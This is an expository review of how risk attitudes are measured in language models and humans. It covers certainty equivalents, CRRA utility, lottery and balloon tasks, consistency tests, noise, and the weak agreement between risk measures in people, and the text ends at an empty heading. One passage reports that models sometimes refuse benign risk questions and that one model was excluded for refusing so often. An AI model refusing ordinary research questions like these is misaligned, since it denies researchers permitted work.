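# Stability of Language Models' Risk Attitudes Across Tasks and Domains

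## Risk attitudes and the tasks that measure them

A risk attitude is the way an agent trades expected gain against the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average gain for a narrower spread, a risk-neutral agent considers only the average, and a risk-seeking agent accepts a lower average for a chance at the best outcome. Economists and psychologists have built many tests of people's risk attitudes, including questionnaires, computer games and choices between lotteries. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models because people increasingly use these models to advise on or make decisions with uncertain outcomes.

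Users want such a test to predict whether a model that prefers a small sure sum to a coin flip for a larger one will also be cautious with a pension fund or a patient. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) includes a pension case, in which the manager of a teachers' fund chooses between an investment projected to return 5.5% a year and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. On paper this resembles the coin flip, with a sure middling amount against an even chance of more or less, but a model may not treat the two choices alike. In people, different measures of risk attitude agree only weakly, and a model's score has to meet several conditions before it can be called a trait of the model. One gamble is enough to define most of these scores.

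### One gamble

In the simplest item that Mikaelson and colleagues use, the model plays a game for tokens that have no value outside the game. It chooses between a sure amount, say 5 tokens, and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The expected value (EV) of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Here the EV is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

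The experimenters then vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, one token at a time. An agent that gambles when the sure amount is 5 and declines the gamble when it is 15 has to switch somewhere in between. The sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble is its certainty equivalent (CE). A CE of 10 means the agent is risk neutral, a lower CE means it is risk averse, and a higher CE means it is risk seeking.

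If the CE is 8, the agent would give up 2 tokens of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty, and those 2 tokens are the risk premium. Papers express the premium differently, and sometimes one paper uses two forms. Mikaelson and colleagues define the raw premium as EV − CE, which is +2 for this agent, but report their results on financial stakes as (CE − EV)/EV, which is −20%. A positive number means risk aversion in the first form and risk seeking in the second.

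Risk premiums expressed as percentages of the EV are also hard to compare across gambles with different spreads. In the pension case, the EV is 7% a year and the worst outcome is 2%, so no sensible agent could have a premium of more than 5 points, or 71% of the EV. In the token game, the premium could reach 100%. To avoid this problem, the same team places the CE on a scale from the gamble's worst outcome (0) to its best (1), where 0.5 is neutral for any even-odds gamble. A CE of 8 tokens is 0.4 on this scale, as is a CE of 6% a year in the pension case, although the pension premium is only 14% of the EV.

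Few agents switch from the gamble to the sure option at a single amount. A model might take the sure option on some tries at 8 tokens and on most tries at 9. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore fit a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of sure choices at each amount, and define the CE as the amount where the curve crosses 50%. Because the sure amounts rise in one-token steps, a model that always gambles against 9 and always takes a sure 10 gets a fitted CE of about 9.5, which counts as perfect neutrality in this set-up.

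### Utility and the parameter r

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the shape of a utility function, which describes how much an agent values different amounts of money. If each extra dollar is worth less to the agent than the one before, the curve bends, and losing 10 dollars lowers utility more than winning 10 dollars raises it. An agent that maximises its average utility will then turn down some gambles that have a higher average payoff than a safer alternative, and the more the curve bends, the more risk-averse the agent is.

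A common choice of curve has a single parameter, r, and the name constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), with u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

At r = 0, the utility curve is a straight line and the agent is risk-neutral. Positive values of r mean risk aversion, and negative values mean risk seeking. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff, and the CE of the token gamble is 5. The agent above, with a CE of 8, has an r of about 0.24.

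"Constant relative" means that the agent gives up the same share of the EV whatever the size of the stakes. If every payoff is multiplied by a thousand, the CE also rises a thousandfold. This assumption about behaviour may be false, and *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) tested it by raising the payoffs in its experiment.

The formula also causes a problem when a payoff is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with r = 1 would take any positive sure amount over the token gamble. The same is true for every r above 1, so the gamble cannot be used to distinguish these agents. Replacing the zero with 5 tokens solves the problem, and the log-utility agent then has a CE of 10, against an EV of 12.5.

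A deeper problem, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, is that r merges two possible reasons for a cautious choice. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have little use for a large sum. The parameter also leaves out loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, Crosetto and Filippin (2013) suspect that loss aversion can affect choices even in tasks where nobody can lose money, because players may treat a safe payoff as a reference point. An advantage of the CE is that measuring it doesn't require assuming a utility function.

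### Choosing among lotteries

The best-known test is Holt and Laury's price list. It has ten rows, each a choice between a safer lottery A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier lottery B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both lotteries have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row. A has the higher expected value in the first four rows, by $1.17 in the first, and B has the higher expected value from the fifth row on. In the last row the higher prize is certain, so the choice is between $2.00 and $3.85, and anyone who understands the task should take B.

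A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B. An agent with r = 0.5 picks A six times, because the average square root of the payoff is still higher for A in the sixth row (1.35 versus 1.30 for B) and is first higher for B in the seventh. Some people switch back and forth, so Holt and Laury use the total number of safe choices of A as the score. Each score corresponds to a range of r.

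| Safe choices | Range of r | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed |

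The price list requires some sense of probabilities. A simpler test keeps every probability at 50% and varies only the prizes. Eckel and Grossman (2008), in *Forecasting risk attitudes*, had students choose among a sure payoff and four gambles of increasing expected payoff and risk. In Crosetto and Filippin's version, the options range from a certain 4 euros, through a gamble between 6 and 3 euros, up to a gamble between 12 euros and nothing. The last option has the highest expected payoff and the most risk, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking people both choose it.

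Later versions add a sixth gamble with the same EV as the fifth but a wider spread, which should attract only risk-seekers. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) gave models a menu of this kind and scored the choice from 1 to 6. The fifth option pays 12 or 60 and the sixth pays 2 or 70, both with an average of 36. The prompt also states each option's expected return and standard deviation, so the model doesn't have to calculate them. Stating them may make the EV more conspicuous than in an ordinary decision.

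In the investment task, the player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a risky asset, instead of choosing from a menu. Gneezy and Potters (1997) introduced the task in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* to study how often investors look at their returns. In Crosetto and Filippin's version, the player has 4 euros, and the asset returns 2.5 times the investment with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing. Each euro invested adds 25 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player invests everything. A risk-seeking player also invests everything, so the task does not separate the two, as Garagnani (2023) notes in *The predictive power of risk elicitation tasks*.

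Ouyang and colleagues offer models $10 and different odds, with a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. If the winnings come on top of the original bet, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average. If the model assumes the winnings include the original bet, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should keep its money. A low bet could therefore result from how the model reads the prompt rather than from caution. They also use a more realistic version, in which the model divides $100 between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond, given the average return and standard deviation of each, and answers on a scale from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything in the fund).

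### Balloons and cards

In some tasks, the risk grows as the player continues. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), the player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a little money with each pump. The player can stop at any time and keep the money, but loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. The score is the number of pumps.

In the usual version, players don't know how likely the balloon is to burst, so a player who stops early may dislike risk or may just expect the balloon to burst soon. Crosetto and Filippin reduced this uncertainty by telling players that the maximum was 100 pumps and that the balloon was equally likely to burst at any point up to it. The average payoff is then highest at 50 pumps, so a risk-neutral player would stop there.

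*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) turns the game into text for language models. There are 30 balloons of three types, with a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of bursting on the first pump. The model has to work out from experience which type is which, so its score depends on learning as well as on risk attitude. With people, researchers usually average the pumps over the balloons that did not burst. That average is undefined for a model that pumps until every balloon bursts. *CogBench* instead averages the attempted pumps over all balloons.

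The Columbia Card Task works similarly. The player decides how many cards to turn over, and each card may bring a further reward or a loss. Turning over more cards counts as taking more risk. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues gave models both this task and the balloon task in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

### Asking directly

The easiest way to measure risk attitudes is to ask about them. A German household survey, the Socio-Economic Panel, has people rate how prepared they are to take risks in general on a scale from 0 to 10, and other surveys have copied the question. Ouyang and colleagues asked models a close variant, with 0 for "completely unwilling to take risks" and 10 for "very willing to take risks". They also asked each model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. These self-reports do not provide a value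 of r, and a rating of 6 out of 10 is not enough to predict which side of a particular gamble the model will take.

One general question also cannot show that a person invests cautiously but climbs mountains. Psychologists built the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale (DOSPERT) to capture such differences. Its 30 items cover ethical, financial, health and safety, social and recreational decisions, with the financial items split into gambling and investment. According to IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences*, people rate how likely they are to do something, such as bet a day's income at the horse races, and how risky they think it is. The second rating is useful because a person may place the bet out of a taste for risk or because it does not seem risky to them.

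When studying people, economists tend to trust lottery tasks more than questionnaires because the tasks can pay out real money. Holt and Laury drew one of the ten rows at random and paid each participant the outcome of the lottery they had chosen in that row. A model cannot keep money, so experimenters can only say in the prompt that the tokens will buy something, and Mikaelson and colleagues say they do not know whether any model treats such consequences as real.

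### Giving the tasks to a model

Unlike a person in an experiment, a model that researchers reach through a programming interface has no record of earlier questions unless the prompt includes them. Most experimenters make use of this. Holt and Laury showed people all ten rows of their list together, but Mikaelson and colleagues, in their main design, present each sure amount in a separate call and don't indicate that other amounts exist, so that the range can't influence the model's choice. The balloon game depends on memory of earlier rounds, so Coda-Forno and colleagues list the previous balloons and their outcomes in every new prompt.

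Separate calls also make repetition easy. Ouyang and colleagues ask each model each question 100 times. Mikaelson and colleagues present each of their eleven sure amounts 50 times, so one CE takes 550 calls. These are repeated draws from one model, so we can learn no more about other models from them than we could about other people by asking one person 550 times.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. A model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word and then picking one. It picks in proportion to those probabilities at temperature 1 and always picks the most probable at temperature 0. A model that puts 60% on the sure option and 40% on the gamble therefore looks mildly cautious at temperature 1 but never gambles at temperature 0. Mikaelson and colleagues use a temperature of 1, Coda-Forno and colleagues use 0, and Ouyang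 and colleagues leave open models at their default settings, typically between 0.3 and 0.7.

Chatbots tend to discuss a gamble at length, so experimenters force a choice. In the token game, the model can answer only with the letter A or B in a fixed format. Ouyang and colleagues tell the model to reply with only a number or an option name. They avoid prompting it to reason step by step because they think this might alter the preference they want to measure. Other experimenters ask for an explanation before the answer. A model may also favour whichever option comes first, so experimenters show each choice in both orders.

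Models sometimes refuse to answer. When Ouyang and colleagues ask models to describe their risk attitude, they count refusals as a separate category. In the investment task, where they report few refusals, they replace each one with the model's average investment. This is harmless if refusals are rare and random, but if a model refuses mainly when a bet looks dangerous, using the average makes it seem more willing to take risks than it is. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so often.

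With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers don't need to sample answers. They can run the model up to the point where its answer would begin and read off the probability of each possible reply. Kocielnik and colleagues score all their tasks and questionnaires this way. The 60/40 model above gets a score of exactly 0.6 from a single run, so researchers can detect small shifts that 50 or 100 samples might miss. But this score is the probability of an immediate answer, and a model that reasons in writing first may choose differently.

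## What a stable risk attitude would have to show

Suppose a model makes mostly safe choices in the price list but pumps the balloon well past the neutral point. These results conflict only if the two tasks measure the same thing. Economists call this assumption procedure invariance. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) describes it as the principle that equivalent elicitation methods produce the same preference ordering. For example, an agent that prefers a gamble to a sure $8 should also refuse to sell that gamble for $8.

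If a model's risk attitude appears to differ between two tasks, the attitude may have changed, the tasks may bring out different attitudes, or the model may have a single attitude and have made a mistake. Holzmeister and Stefan point out that researchers cannot test procedure invariance separately from the stability of preferences. To check that an attitude held steady from one task to the next, they have to assume that both tasks measure it, and vice versa.

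A language model's parameters stay the same between calls unless the developer updates it, so two separate calls can differ only in the prompt and the random draw. A changed risk attitude is then no different from a task that brings out a different attitude, because in both cases the answer depends on the prompt. Researchers can still study how much the answer depends on the prompt, and on which parts.

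Holzmeister and Stefan tried to rule out mistakes by asking 198 students how risky each of their choices felt. The students gave higher ratings in the tasks where they took more risk, so they seem to have been aware of the risks they were taking. This check is less helpful with a model, because its rating of its own choice is a self-report, which may not match its behaviour.

### Six tests of increasing strength

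The weakest requirement is repeatability, meaning that a model gives the same answer when researchers repeat a task or reword it trivially. Mikaelson and colleagues call this stability and measure it across repeated runs of one prompt and across versions of the prompt whose differences should not matter. A model that fails this test has no score to compare with anything else. But passing doesn't show much. For example, a model that always picks the first option will repeat its answer as long as the order of the options stays the same. The World Economic Forum's *Risk-taker or risk-averse?* (2014) notes that, for people, high consistency within one type of task does not mean that the task measures a preference that will transfer to others.

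Rank consistency means that agents keep their order from most to least cautious across choices. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) tested it on employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose coverage for five kinds of insurance and an allocation for their retirement savings. They asked whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one choice also did so in the others. Comparing ranks let them avoid many assumptions about how people form expectations or value money.

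Rank consistency can be enough for someone who wants the most cautious of several models, though that model may still be reckless. Rank consistency may also depend on the size of the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) found that households kept their ranking across insurance choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes.

Level consistency requires an agent to show the same degree of risk aversion everywhere. Rank consistency can be perfect without it, as a hypothetical example from Holzmeister and Stefan shows. In the "bomb" task, a player collects boxes from a set of 100, earns money for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. A risk-neutral player collects 50. Suppose half of the participants collect 60 boxes and choose the third gamble in an Eckel-Grossman menu of six, while the other half collect 70 boxes and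 choose the fourth. The correlation between the tasks is +1, yet everyone is risk-seeking with the boxes and risk-averse with the menu.

To test whether the level of risk aversion is the same across tasks, Holzmeister and Stefan convert each choice to a range of r and check whether the ranges overlap. For example, six safe choices in Holt and Laury's price list imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68. A second task might offer a sure 28 or even-odds gambles between 24 and 36, 20 and 44, 16 and 52, 12 and 60, and 2 and 70. Choosing the gamble between 16 and 52 implies an r between about 0.50 and 0.71, which overlaps with the range from the price list. Choosing the gamble between 20 and 44 implies an r between 0.71 and 1.16, which is just above that range.

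Overlap can also happen by chance. Holzmeister and Stefan used four tasks, which make six pairs, and simulated 10,000 participants who chose at random. The simulated participants' ranges overlapped in 1.3 of the six pairs on average, so one or two overlaps are no evidence of a stable attitude.

A stronger test requires a single value of r to account for an agent's choices in every task. Einav and colleagues found that a common parameter could fit the choices of just over 30% of their sample across all six domains. The fit included a separate adjustment for each domain, the same for everyone, so the result still concerned relative rather than absolute caution. They doubt that anyone can test complete consistency on its own, because the test also depends on modelling assumptions that are hard to check.

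If no single parameter fits an agent's choices, its risk attitude may still be stable, because the formula may be wrong. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a case from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. No utility function for money can produce both preferences, but someone could hold them for a lifetime.

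For users, the most important test is whether the score predicts choices that researchers did not use to calculate it. A formula can fit past choices by accident, but this is less likely with new ones. The predictions should also be compared with a benchmark. Einav and colleagues found that an employee's other insurance choices had about four times as much predictive power for a given insurance choice as a detailed set of demographic facts. For a model, a natural benchmark is the assumption that it always picks the option with the higher EV. A fitted r of 0.05 is worth measuring only if it predicts choices better than this assumption does.

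Finally, the score has to reflect only risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish several reasons for disliking a spread of outcomes. Some agents dislike not knowing the probabilities, some ignore very unlikely outcomes, and some care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about gaining the best. Crosetto and Filippin note that loss aversion can even reverse a ranking of people by risk aversion, because a fairly bold person who hates losses may choose more cautiously than a risk-averse person who doesn't mind them.

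Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, add two higher-order preferences, prudence and temperance, to risk aversion. A prudent agent saves more when its future income becomes less certain, and a temperate one avoids adding a new risk to one it can't escape. Risk aversion alone doesn't determine these behaviors, so two agents with the same certainty equivalent for a coin flip may save different amounts. Researchers testing language models also have to rule out poor arithmetic as an explanation for the models' choices.

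### One attitude, different scores

The raw scores of a perfectly consistent agent can look inconsistent. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility (r = 1) and owns nothing except what the experimenter gives it. Every gamble in the six-option menu has even odds, so the agent's CE for each one is the square root of the product of the two payoffs. The CE is 29.4 for the second option, 29.7 for the third and 28.8 for the fourth, so the agent chooses the third, in the middle of the menu.

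Now the agent receives $10 for the investment task, with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times its bet on top of the bet itself. If W is everything the agent owns and x is the bet, it maximises

0.33 × ln(W + 2.5x) + 0.67 × ln(W − x).

The maximum is at x = 0.062W, so with $10 the agent bets only 62 cents. Someone who compared this bet with the menu choice might conclude that the agent was moderate in one task and extremely timid in the other.

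If the same agent, with the same utility function, also owns $100, it bets 6.2% of $110, or about $6.80. In the menu, it now picks the fifth option, which a risk-neutral agent might also pick. In the price list, it makes four safe choices instead of eight, which changes its Holt and Laury label from "highly risk averse" to "risk neutral".

| Task | Log utility, no other wealth | Log utility, $100 of other wealth | Risk neutral |
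|---|---|---|---|
| Price list: safe choices out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Six-option menu: choice | third | fifth | fifth or sixth |
| Investment task: bet out of $10 | $0.62 | about $6.80 | $10 |

Insurance gives another kind of score. Suppose the agent has $100 and faces a 10% chance of losing $50. The expected loss is $5, which is the fair price of full insurance. The agent values its risky position the same as a certain 100 × 0.5^0.1, or $93.30, so it would pay up to $6.70 for the insurance, 34% above the fair price. If it had $1,000 and faced the same risk, it would pay at most $5.12.

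A model has no agreed background wealth, whereas a person has a bank balance, even if most experimenters ignore it. When a prompt gives the model $10, its total wealth could be $10 or $10 plus the savings of an imagined user. Different prompts may imply different levels of wealth, so the model might appear to have several risk attitudes when only its assumptions about wealth have changed. Experimenters can reduce the problem by stating in the prompt what the decision-maker already owns.

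### From small stakes to large ones

Background wealth also makes it hard to explain why anyone is cautious about small bets. An agent with log utility and $100,000 values an even chance of $15 or $5 at only about an eightieth of a cent less than its $10 average. If such an agent prefers a sure $9, its utility function for total wealth can't be the reason.

The economist Matthew Rabin generalized this argument in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). He proved that if the curvature of the utility function explains even a little caution over modest stakes, it also implies absurd caution over large ones.

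To see why, suppose an agent turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, whatever its wealth. The $110 gain must be worth no more to it than the $100 loss. Because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the last dollar it could win is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar it could lose. These two dollars are $210 apart, so the value of a dollar falls by at least an eleventh each time the agent becomes $210 richer.

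This decline compounds quickly, so once the agent is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Summing the whole series shows that even an infinite gain is worth no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310 of today's dollars. The agent must therefore turn down a coin flip that could lose it $2,310, even if the prize is a billion dollars. Nobody behaves like this, but turning down the smaller bet seems normal.

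Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to many alternatives to expected utility, so switching theories does not by itself avoid the problem. One way out is to suppose that agents judge each gamble by its own gains and losses and ignore what else they own. Loss aversion rests on this assumption, as do the values of r in Holt and Laury's table, which are calculated as if the lottery payoffs were the agent's entire wealth.

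A model's risk premium on a $10 gamble supports very different forecasts for a $10 million gamble, depending on the assumed utility function. If utility depends on total wealth, the small premium implies extreme caution with the large sum. If utility depends only on each gamble's payoffs and r is constant, the premium is the same percentage at both scales. Researchers have to test large stakes directly to find out which forecast is closer.

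### Noise

Even when two tasks measure the same attitude, noise in the scores lowers the correlation between them. The reliability of a task is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between agents. If the noise in the two tasks is independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2).

Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8 and each task has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then only 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, so a strong relationship looks weak. Unreliable measurement may explain much of why people's scores on different risk tasks correlate weakly. When Crosetto and Filippin had people play the bomb task five times, the average correlation between rounds was only about 0.35. If we take 0.35 as the task's reliability, a second task that measured exactly the same attitude with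 as much noise would also correlate with it at only 0.35.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for low correlations between tasks in language models than in people, because researchers can easily repeat a question to a model and average its answers. If one answer has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten independent answers has a reliability of 0.91, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.73. Crosetto and Filippin also suggest that some people vary their answers because repeating the same choice is boring and they lose little by changing it. A model without a record of earlier rounds cannot vary its choices for this reason.

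When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same token gamble prompt, the standard deviation of the CE was only 0.002 tokens for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.31 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If Gemini is neutral in this task and clearly cautious in another, random variation between runs of this prompt can't plausibly explain the difference.

But repetition removes only the noise that differs between runs. If a phrase in the prompt pushes the model towards the sure option, it does so in all 50 runs, and the average will be precise but misleading. To estimate reliability properly, researchers also have to vary the wording.

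### What the sample is

Studies of people usually sample participants, but a study of language models can sample repeated answers to one prompt, different prompts or different models, and each choice supports a different conclusion. Fifty answers to the same prompt show how precisely we have measured a model's response to that prompt. Fifty wordings of the prompt show whether the response holds across similar wordings. Only a sample of models can show whether models that are cautious in one task tend to be cautious in another.

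A correlation across nine independent models has to be above about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship could easily be missed. If each model answered 50 times, treating the 450 answers as independent would make a chance pattern among the nine models look like solid evidence.

The models are usually not independent either. To study change over time, Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes each. Models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, so a quirk in one may appear in the others. If related models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the usual correction for clustered samples implies that an average over fifteen of them is roughly as precise as an average over 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent models.

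Scores on the price list and the balloon game could also rise together if newer models are better at arithmetic. Those models may come closer to the highest EV in both tasks, which would create a correlation even if no model had a lasting attitude to risk. Comparing models within the same generation would help, but would leave even fewer models to compare.

A further problem is that many current models are close to risk-neutral. In one version of the token game, where each of nine models played for itself and the tokens had no further use, Mikaelson and colleagues found certainty equivalents between 9.10 and 9.64 for eight of them. Their order around the risk-neutral value of 9.5 depends on differences smaller than one step between the sure amounts.

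Such a narrow range can bring the correlation between tasks close to zero even when every model is consistent. Suppose the true CEs of a group of models have a standard deviation of 1 token, and the noise in each task has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, here 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the true CEs have a standard deviation of only 0.1 tokens, the same noise gives a reliability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.04. Two tasks that measure the same attitude would then have a correlation of about 0.04.

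Coarse tasks have a similar effect even without noise. Holzmeister and Stefan imagine a sample in which almost everyone has an r of either 1.10 or 0.95. In one task, both groups take the risky option three times. In the other, the first group takes it twice and the second takes it three times. The correlation between the tasks is close to zero, although nobody's preferences have changed. For a group of near-neutral models, comparing each model's level across tasks is therefore more informative than correlating their ranks.

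### Traits and decision rules

Even a model with the same level in every task may not have a risk attitude as a trait, meaning a lasting disposition to trade off expected gain against spread in a particular way. It may instead follow a decision rule, such as calculating each option's expected payoff and choosing the larger. In the token game, this rule gives the same CE as a risk-neutral trait. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are so repeatable because they use this rule, since the calculation gives the same result regardless of how the question is worded.

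A model that maximizes the expected value of the numbers in a prompt can choose differently from a risk-neutral agent when those numbers don't measure what matters. Suppose a patient needs four doses of a medicine to survive and gets no benefit from any more. A doctor can order four doses for certain or take an even chance of ten doses or none. The gamble has the higher expected value in doses, five against four, so the model takes it. An agent that is risk-neutral about survival takes the sure four doses, because they are certain to save the patient, while the gamble does so only half the time.

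A decision rule can also produce cautious choices. Mikaelson and colleagues describe scenarios in which an outcome below a threshold triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Some models seem to follow a rule against risking an outcome below the threshold, and their choices are almost as consistent under rewording as those of a model that maximises expected value. Consistent choices therefore don't show whether a trait or a rule produced them, and the same model may use one rule in scenarios about bridges and another in scenarios about tokens.

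A rule can be as useful as a trait for predicting a model's choices, provided researchers know when the model will apply it. Tests with stated probabilities and payoffs can't show when it will, because they all prompt the same calculation. Researchers would also need tasks where the model has to estimate the odds or where the payoffs aren't numbers.

### When an attitude should vary

A model that fails the test of level consistency may be behaving well. Ten thousand dollars may matter more to a family than to a pension fund, and the people affected by a decision may differ in how much risk they accept. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore consider repeatability generally desirable, but consistency across contexts only sometimes so.

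How a model should treat risk depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as proxies for their users from those that work as off-the-shelf tools. A proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk. If one user would gamble on getting a table at a popular restaurant and another would rather book a mediocre one, their proxies should make different choices, even when both users rate the restaurants the same. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets its risk attitude, or limits it tightly, to achieve good outcomes. Such a tool should treat the two users more alike, though the developer may still make it more cautious with medicines than with restaurants.

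Variation in a model's risk attitude is easier to defend when it follows a change in the value of the outcomes or in the preferences the model should respect. Changing the order of the options affects neither. If a model always requires a larger risk premium when it invests a client's savings than when it plays for tokens, researchers can measure the difference and use it to predict the model's choices. But they have to measure it in both settings, and if the model's risk attitude varies by domain, they have to test it in every domain where people intend to use it.

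## How well risk measures agree in humans

People can be cautious in one task and bold in another, so the same inconsistency in a language model is not necessarily a defect. Different measures of a person's risk attitude correlate only weakly, which researchers call the risk elicitation puzzle. Holzmeister and Stefan trace doubts that risk-taking is a single trait to a 1964 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic. The later studies they review contain about 90 correlations between pairs of tasks, ranging from −0.33 to 0.86. Because this range is so wide, a study of only two tasks could support almost any conclusion about how well risk measures agree.

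### Six tasks and 1,507 people

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 healthy adults six behavioural tasks. Participants did not show the same absolute level of risk-taking in every task, or even keep their rank from most to least cautious.

The team also fitted cumulative prospect theory, which describes choices with several parameters rather than a single score per task. These parameters measure how quickly extra money loses its appeal, how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and how far a person overweights small probabilities. They were also inconsistent across tasks, which suggests that the tasks don't disagree only because a single score mixes the parameters in different proportions.

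*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used the same participants and a larger set of measures. Eight behavioural tasks, including a price list, the balloon game, the card task and several sets of lotteries, produced nine scores per person. The average correlation between these scores was 0.08.

They also ranked everyone from 1 to 1,507 on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the tasks agreed perfectly, each person would get the same rank every time, and the averages would spread over the whole range. If the tasks had nothing in common, high and low ranks would cancel out and most averages would fall near the middle. The averages for the behavioural tasks were distributed almost as they would be if the ranks were random.

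Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when they are measured. On this view, a person works out an answer with whatever strategy the task invites, rather than recalling a stored certainty equivalent. In a price list that might mean comparing the odds row by row, and in the balloon game it might mean pumping until the balloon looks too full. The team found that participants changed strategies between tasks, which explained at least part of the inconsistency. In a summary of the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, the project behind both papers, the researchers add that these differences in strategy were not very systematic. This makes it hard to defend the idea of a single trait by sorting people into a few types of decision-maker.

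### Questionnaires agree better than tasks

The participants in Basel and Berlin spent a whole day completing 39 measures. These included behavioural tasks, 22 self-report scores (such as the general risk question and the DOSPERT scales), and eight scores for how often people did risky things, such as smoking, gambling or taking drugs. The self-reports agreed with one another more than the tasks agreed with one another, but the self-reports and tasks hardly agreed.

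Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They collected data from long-running surveys that had measured people repeatedly. Their analysis of agreement between measures covered 356 measures, 460,333 respondents and 65,432 correlations, which averaged 0.17.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
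|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky activities, with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-reports with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they call R by analogy with g, the general factor of intelligence. Their model splits the variation in each measure into a part shared with measures of every kind, a part shared with a small group of related measures, and a remainder. The two shared parts together explained 31% of the variation, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models explain about 50% of the variation in intelligence tests. R explained some of the variation in self-reports and in reports of risky activities, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. When the researchers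 kept only the measures that fitted the model best, 13 remained and none was a behavioural task.

R was also very stable. When 109 participants repeated all the measures six months later, their two sets of R values correlated at 0.85, compared with an average of 0.68 for individual self-reports and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. So people do have a lasting risk attitude, but the tasks economists built to reveal it mostly fail to measure it.

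Frey and colleagues argue that a shared self-image is not the only reason self-reports agree. They cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's ratings of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. They suggest that people answer questions about risk-taking by recalling real episodes, which stay much the same from one question to the next. Their sessions had a fixed order with the questionnaires close together, which could have made the questionnaires agree more, but the tasks did not agree even though they were also close together.

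Economists sometimes choose survey questions because the answers correlate with paid choices in an experiment. Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) argue that this can produce unreliable measures. In data from over 13,000 participants, they found only weak correlations between self-assessments and traditional tasks with real payoffs.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

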